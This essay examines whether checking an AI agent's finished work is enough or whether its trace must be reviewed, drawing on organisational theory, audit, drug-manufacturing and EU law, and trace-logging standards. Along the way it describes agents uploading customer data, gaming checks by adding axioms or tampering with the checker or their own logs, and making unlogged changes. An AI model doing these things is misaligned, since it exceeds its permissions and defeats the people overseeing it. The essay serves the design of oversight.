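Supporters of result review often point out that managers don't watch their employees' every move. Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, describes a company division where this was true of the purchasing department but not the warehouse. The 22 purchasing employees bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. Manufacturers competed on price, so the purchasing manager could check each decision against the lowest cost without following how the buyer had reached it. The warehouse had about 1,400 employees, and its foremen watched them work because the company had no equally cheap way to measure what each person had achieved. Storing and packing goods takes more people than ordering them, but Ouchi attributes part of the difference in staff size to the cost of supervision.

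He sorts work by whether an organisation can measure the output and whether it knows which steps lead to a good one.

| | Knows which steps work | Doesn't know which steps work |
|---|---|---|
| Can measure the output | Watch either (Apollo moon programme) | Measure the output (fashion boutique) |
| Can't measure the output | Watch the steps (tin-can plant) | Neither works (research laboratory) |

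Nobody can write down what makes a good fashion buyer, but a shop can judge one by counting the dresses it had to mark down. A supervisor in a tin-can plant who sees every machine and worker do the right thing knows that the cans are good without looking at them. NASA could have checked Apollo by its result or by its steps, but one failure would have been so serious that hundreds of ground controllers monitored every step.

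The billing repair resembles Apollo in that the company can test the invoices and also knows roughly how a careful engineer would proceed. The choice between checking the result and checking the steps therefore depends on which is less of a burden, and the comparison comes out differently for agents than for people. Ouchi counts resentment among the drawbacks of close supervision, since people who feel watched tend to do only what they must. There is no good evidence that agents resent a log, and keeping one takes little effort, though a person still has to spend time reading it.

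Ouchi's table leaves out side effects because it covers only how to get good output. But the purchasing department he describes had a rule about them. The supervisor could judge buyers by price alone, yet strictly reminded them never to accept gifts from suppliers. If a buyer took a gift and still chose the cheapest supplier, the order wouldn't show that the rule had been broken. In *Organizational Control*, Ouchi and Maguire (1975) studied employees at five levels of hierarchy and found that watching behaviour and measuring output are not substitutes for each other.

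### Four conditions

Suppose the engineer has tested the billing program and found it correct. The trace could still contain four kinds of thing worth knowing. A step may have affected the deliverable in a way the engineer didn't check, or affected something other than the deliverable. It may have broken a rule, whether or not it had any effect. Or it may show how the agent is likely to behave next time. It is hard to think of a fifth. The argument for result review therefore goes through if:

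1. the reviewer can check the deliverable fully against what the person wanted;
2. the steps had no side effects, or the agent worked in confinement that ruled them out;
3. no rule governs how the agent does the work;
4. nobody uses the check as evidence about the agent's next task.

The reviewer also needs grounds for believing all this without reading the trace, because reading it would be a process review. For side effects, those grounds usually have to come from confining the agent. If the agent works on a copy of the program, on a machine with no network connection, the engineer can rule out the upload by checking the machine's settings. But an agent without a network connection can't do some tasks, such as booking a train.

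The Extreme Networks officer gives an example where these grounds are missing. At 4 a.m. an agent fixes a fault in a company's network, and in the morning a person reads the logs, assumes that all is well and moves on. But the agent also made three changes that were broader than intended and don't appear in the logs. The officer blames poor controls. He advises judging outcomes provided the system stayed within its boundaries, and he wants people to review actions where necessary, so his position is more moderate than the slogan about outcomes suggests.

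When a condition fails, reviewing the result leaves a particular gap, which the company can accept if little is at stake. Someone doesn't necessarily have to read all 200 steps. *READY or Not* (2026) similarly says that the need for evidence about process depends on the workflow, and adds that this evidence must come from observable records such as tool calls, not from unrecorded reasoning. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) disagrees, and argues that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors. That is probably right for most work, but mathematics is a clear exception.

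### A proof that Lean accepts

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The author states the theorem formally and then gives a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every inference follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and any stated assumptions. The proof's validity doesn't depend on whether it came from a professor or from an agent that made 5,000 failed attempts first.

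The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what somebody wanted it to mean. Suppose a mathematician asks whether two cubes can add up to another cube, and has positive whole numbers in mind. If the formal statement allows zero, the agent can prove that they can:

0³ + 1³ = 1³

Lean will correctly accept this proof, but the proof is of a different statement from the one requested. A person therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. They should also check the proof's axioms, the statements it assumes without proof, because an agent could "prove" a theorem by adding it as an axiom. Lean can list these axioms. The reviewer should run the check on a clean copy of Lean, in case the agent altered the one in its workspace. All of this is result review, and the reviewer doesn't have to read the proof itself, which may run to thousands of lines.

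Lean's check doesn't detect side effects. An agent looking for help might have posted the mathematician's unpublished conjecture on a public forum, so the agent still has to be confined. There may also be rules about method, as in a competition that forbids outside help. But the mathematician doesn't need this proof as evidence about the agent's next one, because Lean will check that one too. If the agent is confined and there are no rules about method, a mathematician who has checked the statement and the axioms doesn't need the trace.

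### Code that passes its tests

Tests are a weaker check because they cover only the cases somebody thought of. The billing program may round every old invoice correctly and still get refunds wrong.

People can also misjudge how much their tests show. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents' work. They tested the code and looked at its output, but did not make the particular check that would have revealed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found defects much more often on some than on others. This is a good reason to distrust the feeling of having checked enough, but not in itself a reason to read the trace, since a better test of the code would also have exposed the defect.

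StrongDM's method depends on building better tests. The team supplies specifications and scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish, and agents write code and run it until it performs well. According to jmason.ie (2026), StrongDM often stores the scenarios outside the code, like a holdout set, which is data that developers keep back for a final test. This makes it harder for an agent to write code that only works on the test. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, places the team at the "Dark Factory" level, where no human even looks at the code.

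That isn't result review in the sense used here, since no person examines the deliverable. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that no human reviewed the code, wrote the test that validated it or built the replica it ran against. If agents made the same wrong assumption in all three, the code would pass. A post on jmason.ie expresses interest in the scenarios but worry about the quality of the code, particularly in a security product. The worry seems justified, because software with a security hole can behave perfectly in every scenario until someone attacks it.

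Even if the tests were complete, the billing company's customer data would still be on the debugging site. The company could have prevented the upload by letting the agent reach only the currency library's manual pages on the internet. It would then have a good case for reviewing only the change, at least if it treated each repair separately. But a company that likes the first repair will probably supervise the agent less on the second, as the developers Debois describes do. It is then treating correct invoices as evidence that the agent is careful with customer data, which they can't show.

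### A research paper

Readers of a research paper want to know whether the finding is true. Luo and colleagues' tests showed that they may not be able to tell from the paper alone, because it can leave out the runs with worse results.

Sometimes the reader can avoid this problem by running the finished method on new data. If it works there, the earlier selection no longer matters to the claim that it works. This may take an afternoon for a small program, but it could take years for a drug trial.

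Ouchi thinks that neither kind of measurement works for research. Nobody can list the steps that lead to a discovery, and it may take 10, 20 or even 50 years for anyone to fully appreciate one. Companies therefore choose scientists who have absorbed the values of their profession through long training, and then largely trust them. A company that uses an AI scientist can't rely on a doctorate in the same way, but it does have the trace, which is more useful here than you would expect from Ouchi's table. Statisticians know many steps that spoil a test, such as looking at the test scores before choosing which run to report. A reviewer can look for those steps without any theory of how good research happens.

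Research usually has a rule about the method too, because researchers expect each other to disclose how many experiments they ran. A paper by an agent therefore fails the conditions even if the agent was confined and its finding is true.

### A patient's insurance appeal

Suppose an insurer refuses to pay for a patient's scan, and the patient asks an agent to appeal. The agent collects medical records, reads the policy, asks a clinic for a supporting note and sends the insurer a letter.

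A person can check the appeal letter fairly well. The patient's doctor can compare it with the medical record, and anyone willing to take the time can compare it with the policy. They should do this even if the insurer pays, because an appeal may succeed on a false claim, for example that the patient had already tried six weeks of physiotherapy.

The letter doesn't show what the agent disclosed while preparing it. In Anthropic's study of tool calls, a Claude model rated groups of similar actions for risk from 1 to 10. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4, one of the higher scores in a sample where most actions were low-risk. If the agent sends a diagnosis to the wrong clinic, nobody can undo the disclosure. The agent must also follow consent rules, some of them legal requirements. In the patient-advocacy benchmark, agents broke such rules in many runs that reached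 the right outcome. An organisation that handles hundreds of appeals and checks only the letters would be relying on the agent to respect consent every time.

The patient could avoid most of these problems by downloading their own records, giving them to a confined agent that only drafts the letter, and sending the letter themselves after the doctor has checked it. Reviewing the result would then cover almost everything that matters. But the patient would have to do the phoning and form-filling, which may be what they wanted to avoid.

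### What a further signal is worth

Economists have studied a closely related problem, in which an employer sees the outcome of someone's work but not the work itself. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asks when it helps to observe more than the outcome. In one of his examples, the owner of a machine sees how long it runs but not how carefully a repairman maintains it. Paying the repairman by running time encourages care but also penalizes him for bad luck. If the owner can find out which component failed, and one component was beyond the repairman's control, a contract can pay him more when the failure wasn't his fault, which can leave both of them better off.

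In general, let *a* be the worker's action, *x* the outcome and *y* the further signal. The signal is worthless exactly when the probability of seeing *x* and *y* together splits into two factors:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

The action appears only in the factor that doesn't contain the signal *y*, so someone who already knows the outcome learns nothing about the action from the signal. In every other case the signal is worth having, however noisy it is.

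For the billing repair, the outcome is the submitted change and the further signal is the trace. The change would look the same with or without the upload, so the trace adds information about the agent's conduct and therefore has value by Holmström's criterion. But almost any trace would meet that criterion, including a trace of failed attempts at a proof before the agent found one that Lean accepted.

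The result also assumes that the signal costs nothing, and Holmström points out that it doesn't show how valuable a signal is. He assumes a worker who dislikes effort and risk, and whose pay can depend on the signal. (*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) replaces one of his more technical assumptions.) An AI agent isn't paid, so the part about incentives doesn't apply between a company and its agent. It might apply between the company and the business that sold it the agent, since the seller has a reason to cut costs and a contract could make payment depend on what the traces show. The part about inference does apply to the agent, because a trace can reveal conduct that the final result doesn't show, whatever the agent's motives.

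Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, recounts how his work moved from narrow models of pay for performance to models of employees with several tasks. The later models are closer to the billing case, because the agent had to repair the rounding and also look after the customers' data, and the invoices measure only the repair.

Holmström's 1979 paper also describes two ways an employer can check less often. The employer can look into the work only when the outcome is bad, or can check at random. Neither works quite as well for agents. The billing repair turned out well, so a company that opened traces only after bad results would never have opened its trace.

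Random checks can keep a human worker honest even if they are very rare, provided that the penalty is high enough. Fining an agent makes no sense, so random checks can find faults but not deter them. If the company reads one trace in ten, it will miss a single upload nine times out of ten. It does much better against a habit. If the agent uploads customer data in every run, the chance that at least one of 30 runs falls into the sample is

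1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

This is somewhat reassuring, because the agents in the patient-advocacy tests tended to repeat the same breach, but most of the uploads will have happened by then.

### Whether watching changes the work

More information can also do harm. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) considers an expert who wants to appear competent. In a simple version of his example, an adviser tells a client to buy or sell. The client should buy in a boom and sell in a slump, and booms and slumps are equally likely. Half the advisers are good. A good adviser always recognises a boom but can only guess in a slump, while a bad one guesses in both.

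Seeing a boom coming is therefore a sign of ability. If the client sees what the adviser recommends, an adviser who expects a slump has a reason to say "buy" anyway, because a good adviser would be more likely to say it. All advisers then recommend the same thing whatever they privately think, and are right half the time. If the client sees only whether the advice turned out right, advisers do best by following their own judgement, and are right five times in eight.

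Prat mentions that pension funds in the United States, whose investors discuss strategy with the managers, appeared to do worse than mutual funds, whose investors typically look at yearly returns. This fits the model, but other differences between the funds could explain it.

In Prat's model, the harm comes from the adviser expecting to be watched. Once the adviser has acted, the client always gains by looking. An engineer who reads the billing trace after the run is in the same position as that client, because reading it can't change what the agent did, and an AI model doesn't normally learn from one customer's opinion of it. The agent might behave differently if its instructions mentioned a reviewer, but the company can test that by running it with and without the mention.

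Developers have more reason to worry, because training a model on people's ratings of its steps rewards steps that look like those of a capable agent. The model could learn to run tests for show, or to avoid an unusual method that would have worked better. Prat finds that watching actions is safer when the client can also see their consequences, which suggests that developers should rate steps knowing everything those steps caused, including side effects. This conflicts with the precaution against outcome bias, which is to judge the steps before knowing how the work turned out. That precaution suits an engineer judging one upload better than a developer who rewards thousands of runs.

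## What do auditing, manufacturing and the law require?

Long before companies used AI agents, people took responsibility for work they hadn't done themselves. An audit partner signs an opinion on accounts that a team has checked. A drug manufacturer sells tablets that it can't test without destroying them, and a bank refuses a loan because another company's software produced a low score. The rules in these fields give some idea of whether the billing engineer, who saw only the finished change, could claim to have reviewed the agent's work.

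### What an audit supervisor has to check

An audit of a company's accounts ends in a report giving the auditor's opinion on whether the accounts are fair. The engagement partner, who is responsible for the audit, may lead a large team. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets the rules for auditors of listed companies. Its standard on supervision, *AS 1201*, requires supervisors to evaluate whether team members performed and documented their work, whether each procedure achieved its objective, and whether the results support the conclusions.

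Suppose an audit assistant is supposed to test 40 invoices, looks at only ten, and reports that the sales figure is right. The figure may well be right, but the partner has less evidence for the opinion than the plan called for, and the reported conclusion doesn't show this. The partner therefore has to review the process, reading enough of the team's records to determine that the team carried out the audit as planned and that the evidence supports the opinion.

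The PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires audit records to show clearly that the team did the work, and to identify who did it, who reviewed it and when. An auditor sampling invoices, for example, might record that the sample started with invoice 452 and included every 40th one after that, so that somebody else can pull out the same invoices. The amended version, which takes effect on 15 December 2026, keeps the requirement to identify the reviewer.

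Auditors must also keep information that contradicts their final conclusion on a significant issue. Under a similar rule, the AI scientists that Luo and colleagues tested would have had to show the reviewer their losing runs. If someone later doubts that the team carried out a procedure, the auditor needs persuasive evidence that it did. A spoken explanation can clarify written evidence but is not enough alone. An agent's closing message seems to deserve about the same weight as a spoken explanation, since it too describes the work afterwards.

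Many countries outside the United States use the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which come from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), publishes UK editions. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 220* (2021), the UK edition of ISA 220 (Revised), requires the partner to review the team's records at appropriate points during the audit and before signing. The partner must also review the accounts and the auditor's report, but reading only those two documents would not meet the standard.

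### How much a partner may leave unread

Under the same standard, the partner "need not review all audit documentation". The partner must review significant matters, including difficult or contentious judgements, and uses professional judgement to choose what else to read. Other team members review much of the rest, with the more experienced checking the work of the less experienced. A firm can require them to review every working paper or only selected ones.

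The extent of the review depends on risk. Under AS 1201, supervisors consider the complexity of the company, the nature of the work, the risk of a material error in the accounts, and the skill of the person doing it. ISA 220 also allows a less detailed review if the same person did the same work last year and little has changed. Developers similarly check an agent less closely after watching it handle many edits correctly. But an agent with the same product name may be running on a different model, so it may not be comparable to the same person returning.

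The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230* (2025) requires auditors to document who reviewed the work, when, and to what extent, so a partner who reads selectively has to record that. Reviewers don't have to sign every working paper, but the file must show which work they reviewed. By this standard, the billing company's note that a person reviewed the agent's work would be inadequate, because it leaves out that the person read the change but none of the steps.

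Audits involving several firms are the closest parallel to subagents. The lead auditor gives the other firm written instructions and reviews its description of its planned procedures. Afterwards, the other firm must affirm in writing that it followed the instructions, or explain where it did not. The lead auditor must also obtain and review some of the other firm's records, including any significant findings that contradict its conclusions. In the billing case, the main agent received four closing messages from its subagents. At best, these correspond to the written affirmations, not the records.

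In a larger audit, the second firm may supervise a third. The lead auditor then evaluates that supervision and considers it when deciding how much of the third firm's work to review, if any. The PCAOB thus lets auditors rely on a chain of reviews, but every person or firm in the chain is bound by the same standards, unlike a main agent that accepts its subagents' reports.

### Agents in the audit

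In 2026, the accounting firm KPMG used more than 100 AI agents to audit a UK-listed company alongside its ordinary audit. According to The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026), the agents gathered and analysed data, documented it and drafted conclusions. Staff periodically checked the agents' work and challenged their conclusions, and a partner signed off the experiment. In one area, a person had to step in because an agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents. KPMG did not rely on the agents' audit when it signed its opinion, but it plans to extend the experiment to up to 20 larger audits.

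If a firm did rely on such an audit, it's unclear how the supervision rules would apply. ISA 220 defines the engagement team as partners, staff and other individuals who carry out audit procedures. An agent is not an individual, so the partner's duty to review team members' work doesn't directly cover the agent's work. The standard treats software as a resource, which the partner must use appropriately. A firm could argue that it only has to test the agent beforehand, as it would test a spreadsheet.

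That argument is weak for agents. A spreadsheet adds a column the same way each time, so a firm that tests it once learns a good deal about how it will add the next column. An agent chooses which contracts to open and what to do about a missing page, and a supervisor would check those choices if an assistant had made them. The partner must determine that there is enough evidence for the opinion, whoever or whatever gathered it. Mark Babington of the FRC told The Irish Times, "Whatever technology a firm uses, the auditor remains accountable". The FRC took the same position in March in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026).

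The guidance it was announcing, the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), uses "review" in a way that could help the billing engineer. "Review" means examining a tool's final outputs, so an auditor who examined only an agent's final output has reviewed it. Looking at an agent's intermediate outputs is part of "oversight", which also includes authorising the agent to continue and choosing its next action. Oversight takes place at control points the firm sets in advance. For example, a person might step in when the agent has finished a draft or before it takes a certain kind of action.

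But this claim is about one tool's output. The standards on supervision and records still apply to the whole audit, so an auditor can't use the definition to argue that reading the final output covers everything. Even reviewing an output can involve more than reading it. For an AI-written summary, the FRC suggests that the reviewer may read the source material to confirm that the summary has the key points right.

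The guidance leaves the amount of review and oversight to professional judgement. A firm may review less if a tool has performed consistently well in testing and staff know how to use it. Firms also have reason to check the intermediate steps, because small errors can grow as one component passes them to the next, and the goal an agent works towards can drift as the system repeatedly compresses the original request. An early check can also save the firm from repeating a long run.

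Audit firms can expect more advice on supervising and reviewing work done with AI tools, which participants in the IAASB's international roundtables named as a practical challenge (*Technology Quality Management Roundtables Feedback*, 2026). Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026) reports that the first of four guides came out in November and that the guide on using and overseeing the tools during an audit should follow in 2027. The IAASB states that the guides will not add requirements. Auditors will therefore still be applying rules designed for human teams.

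### Drugs that pass their tests

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes further than the audit regulators in rejecting review of the result alone. In its 2011 guidance *Process Validation: General Principles and Practices*, it says manufacturers can't adequately assure a drug's quality merely by inspecting or testing it, during production or at the end. They have to build quality into the product and control each step of manufacturing.

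One reason is statistical. Many tests destroy the product, so the manufacturer can test only a sample. Suppose one vial in 1,000 is contaminated, and the manufacturer tests 20 vials from a large batch. The chance that all 20 are clean is

0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98

The contaminated batch would pass 98 per cent of the time. Like software tests, tests of a drug can also miss problems nobody thought to look for, such as an unexpected impurity.

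Process validation means gathering evidence, from process design through commercial production, that a process can consistently deliver a good product. The guidance divides this into three stages. The manufacturer first designs the process and works out which variations matter, such as differences in how long a powder is mixed. It then shows that the equipment and the process work under commercial conditions, usually with more sampling and closer scrutiny than in routine production. After that, it keeps collecting data to make sure the process stays under control.

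FDA regulations, unlike FDA guidance, are binding. They require a drug manufacturer's quality control unit to review the production and control records of each batch before release, to determine whether staff followed the written procedures. Those records identify who performed each significant step and who supervised or checked it. The manufacturer may test only a sample of the tablets, but it must review the records of every batch. Under US law, a drug counts as adulterated if the manufacturer breached good manufacturing practice, even if there is nothing wrong with the tablets.

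Sometimes manufacturing records can replace a test of the product. For certain drugs sterilised by heat in their final containers, the FDA can allow a manufacturer to release a batch based on the sterilisation data, without testing finished units for sterility. Data showing that the temperature and time were right are better evidence that the batch is sterile than 20 vials that test sterile.

A company could not validate the billing agent in quite this way. Validation works because the manufacturer repeats the same process thousands of times, with the same ingredients and machine settings, whereas the agent chooses its steps for each task. Completing 1,000 repairs without an upload is some evidence about the next repair, but the next fault may be the first that leads the agent to a debugging site. A company can make the agent's process more like the manufacturer's by keeping more of it constant,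 for instance by limiting the agent to a few tools and approved websites. It could also treat a new model as a change to the process and test the agent again.

### A credit score that counted as the decision

In data protection law, the main question is whether a person really made the decision. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

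In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice limited organisations' ability to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off every decision. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA for the data it held. SCHUFA supplied the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the details as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

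The Court of Justice asked whether producing the score could itself be a decision under Article 22. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and the calculation was automated. The remaining issue was how much the score affected the applicant. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice concluded that SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly" in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

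The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the rules on automated decision-making would not require SCHUFA to explain its scoring to the applicant. The lender would have to answer the applicant's questions, but it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The same reasoning could apply to a person who signs off on an agent's conclusion. Suppose an agent reads loan applications and recommends refusing some, and a bank employee reads only the recommendations and refuses nearly all of those applicants. A court could well find that the agent's recommendation was the decision, even though the employee signed every refusal. In their guidelines on automated decisions, European data protection authorities likewise require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

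The judgment leaves some of this open because SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies. A bank with its own agent would face the more direct question of whether its decision was solely automated. The Court also didn't define how much a lender must rely on a score to "draw strongly" on it. As with approval prompts, a high rate of agreement with the score wouldn't show whether the employee had examined the cases.

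Article 22 also doesn't clearly require the employee to read the agent's trace. An employee who studied the applicant's file and reached an independent view could make a real decision without looking at the agent's steps. The law seems to require the employee to consider the applicant's case as well as read the recommendation, but not necessarily to review how the agent handled the case.

A bank couldn't give the applicant the log of 200 tool calls as an explanation either. In 2025, the Court held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) that people are entitled to an intelligible account of how an automated system used their data to reach its result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement.

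The billing repair involves no decision about a person, so Article 22 doesn't apply. But the upload could still be a personal data breach under the GDPR. An organisation normally has to report a breach to the authorities within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the company reviews only the change, it may not become aware of the breach until a customer complains.

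### Logs under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act directly addresses records and human oversight, but its detailed duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include many systems that screen job applications or assess people's creditworthiness, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that repairs billing software would probably not be high-risk.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring how the system operates. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to keep the logs under their control. They must keep them for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

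Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

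None of these articles specifies what share of the logs a person must read. A recruitment company that kept a log of every step its screening agent took for six months, but never opened the file, would comply with the duty to keep logs. It might still breach other duties, because deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If those instructions required the company to read the log whenever the agent rejected an unusually large number of applicants, it would have to do so. Effective oversight can also require someone to read the logs in a particular case.

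The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions, such as for law enforcement where the requirement is disproportionate under the law. For some of these systems, the log must also identify the people who did the verification, much as an audit file identifies the reviewer. Even this strict rule concerns the result more than the system's steps, because people have to verify the identification.

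All these duties have been postponed. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### How far the rules carry over to agents

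| Field | Is seeing the finished product enough? | What else is required? | How selective may people be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial auditing | No | Review of records of how the team did the work | Partners may choose what to read beyond significant matters, but must record the extent |
| US drug manufacturing | No | A validated process and a review of each batch's records | They may test samples of the product, but must review the records of every batch |
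| GDPR Article 22 | Probably not, if the person simply adopts the output | Real human judgement on the case, unless an exception applies | A person has to consider each decision |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The Act doesn't define when work counts as reviewed | Logs, monitoring and people able to intervene | The Act sets no share of logs to read |

The rules for auditing and drug manufacturing clearly require process review. An auditor or quality control unit that had seen only the finished product would not have reviewed the work in the sense their rules require. The two European laws address the question less directly. Article 22 covers who makes the decision, and the AI Act covers whether people can supervise the system.

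Auditing looks like the best model for agents because it combines process review with selective reading. But an audit partner who skips most of the working papers relies on the people who prepared them and first reviewed them. Those people have professional duties and can lose their jobs for recording a test they never did. If a company reads one agent trace in ten, there may be no such person who prepared or reviewed the other nine. The company has one advantage over the partner, because the harness records the agent's steps as they happen, whereas an audit assistant writes up their own work.

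Even supervisors following the audit rules might have missed the billing upload, because they read working papers mainly to see whether the evidence supports the opinion. An assistant who emailed a client's payroll to a friend would be unlikely to record it there. ISA 220 separately requires the partner to stay alert for breaches of ethical rules throughout the audit, by observing and, where necessary, asking questions. For an agent, the company would have to look for such breaches in the trace.

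## What record must exist before the steps can be counted?

An audit partner who skips most of the working papers can still count them, but a company that reads part of an agent's work can count the agent's steps only if the trace recorded them. If the billing engineer has read 60 steps and the trace holds only the main agent's 120, the engineer has read half of it. If the trace also holds the subagents' 80 steps, the engineer has read 30 per cent. And if the trace never recorded the upload, the engineer could read every entry without finding it.

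### What the entries have to contain

A bare list of steps would be enough for counting, but a reviewer also needs to know what each step did and which task it belonged to.

| What the trace should hold | What the billing company can't do without it |
|---|---|
| An identifier shared by all steps of one task | Pick out the repair from everything else its agents did that day |
| A link from each subagent to the agent that started it | See that the subagents' 80 steps were part of the repair |
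| The input and output of each step | Tell that a command sent a file, and which file |
| The time of each step | Match the upload to a line in the network log |
| The account and permissions the agent used | Tell the agent's actions from those of the engineer whose login it borrowed |
| Any approval, with what the approver saw | Find out whether the engineer saw the customer data or only a file name |

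An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine recommends keeping much the same evidence. It recommends recording the permissions in force when the agent acted, since they may have changed by the time anyone investigates. It also recommends that a separate system, not the model's own reasoning, decide whether an action is allowed and record that decision. A company can test itself by picking one consequential action from last week and trying to explain it from existing records. The test is sensible, but a company can pick only an action it knows about, so in the billing case it could not pick the upload.

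According to the article, an agent that summarises public documents needs less record-keeping than one that can move money. The company has less choice where the law requires logs, as the EU's AI Act will for high-risk systems.

### What OpenTelemetry records

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for recording what software does, so that one company's tools can read another's records. Its basic unit is the span, which describes one operation, with a start time, an end time and a link to the operation that caused it. A subagent's spans are linked to the caller's only if the harness passes the caller's identifier to the subagent.

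OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define standard names for agent operations, such as "invoke_agent" for running an agent and "execute_tool" for a tool call. Much of what a reviewer needs is optional. The record of an agent's run must name the operation and the model's provider, but it needs a conversation identifier only "when available". Inputs and outputs aren't recorded unless someone turns that on, and the software may shorten them. The tables for creating and running agents include the agent's name and version, but have no field for its permissions or for a person's approval. A company can add such fields, but other companies' tools won't be able to interpret them.

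One good reason to leave out inputs and outputs is that they are likely to contain personal data. A full trace of the billing repair would hold a second copy of the customer records that the agent should never have uploaded. But without the inputs, the upload would look like any other of the 25 commands. A company could keep the full content for steps that reach outside the workspace and only the file names for the rest.

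The conventions also make it easy to mistake spans for steps. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* give each call to the model its own span, separate from the tool call it may lead to. In the earlier example of the failing tests, the agent called the model four times and made five tool calls. The run as a whole adds one more span, so someone who counted spans would report ten steps instead of five.

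In April 2026 OpenTelemetry still listed the agent conventions as in development. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to them in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.41, for example, required the tool's name in the label of each tool call. OpenTelemetry asks products that already follow version 1.36 or earlier not to switch by default, so a company that uses two agent products may find the same kind of step under two names.

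Some vendors ask for more than the standard does. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, requires the conversation identifier on every span, because its display can't group the steps of a task without it. When an agent hands work to a subagent, the calling agent records the handover, and the subagent then records its own steps under a separate name. According to Honeycomb, the display shows an agent as "Unknown" if its name is missing.

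Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, a proposal from developers of the website software, describes the problems caused when a project invents its own way of linking records. Drupal used undocumented prefixes in the records to link an agent's calls to those of its subagents. Every tool that displayed the run had to decode these prefixes to group the calls, and the project had already released a new prefix that none of the existing tools could read. A dashboard could therefore leave out some of a run's steps even though nobody had deleted them.

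### How the total goes wrong

A harness logs the commands it runs, but not necessarily everything those commands trigger. If the billing agent runs a script that contacts ten servers, the trace may show only one step. A script can also keep running in the background after the agent has finished and its log has closed.

Sometimes the log has every step but nobody can put the steps together. Because Anthropic couldn't join its API calls into sessions, its figure of 0.8 per cent for irreversible calls doesn't show how many runs contain one. The answer could be almost anything. Suppose every run makes 200 calls. If the irreversible ones are scattered at random, the share of runs with at least one is

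1 − 0.992²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.80

If they are all in a few runs that do little else, the share is about one in 100. A company deciding how many runs to open would need to know which case is closer to the truth.

Deleted transcripts and summarised conversations make the total too small. This makes the company's figures look better, because the entries someone has read become a larger share of those that survive.

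An agent may also be able to change its own log if the log is stored on the machine where the agent runs commands. Immediately copying each entry to another machine, where the agent can't edit it, removes most of this risk, but doesn't help if the agent can interfere with the entry before the harness writes it.

### Checking the trace against a second record

Nobody can find the missing steps by reading the trace, but the company can compare the trace with a record made by another system. Suppose the billing company's firewall logs every request that leaves the agents' machines, and stores the log where the agents can't reach it. The log lists 500 requests in one month. For each request, the company looks for a step in the traces with a matching time and address. Because the subagents use their own accounts, the company can also separate their requests from the main agents'.

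| Sent by | Requests in the network log | Of these, found in the traces | Record completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 300 | 294 | 98% |
| Subagents | 200 | 156 | 78% |
| Total | 500 | 450 | 90% |

The company can estimate that its traces hold about 90 per cent of the steps that send requests, and that most of the gaps are in the subagents' records. It shouldn't apply this figure to file reads, because they don't pass through the firewall. For queries and changes to customer records, it could compare its traces with the database's own log.

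The network log can be incomplete, as long as it misses requests at random, because the remaining ones are still a fair sample. The estimate fails when both records miss the same steps. For example, if an agent sent data out through a connection that neither the harness nor the firewall covered, the 90 per cent figure would not change.

The comparison is also useful in the other direction. If a trace shows that the agent sent a notice to a customer but the network log shows no such request, either the log has a gap or the trace entry is wrong.

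### Messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated

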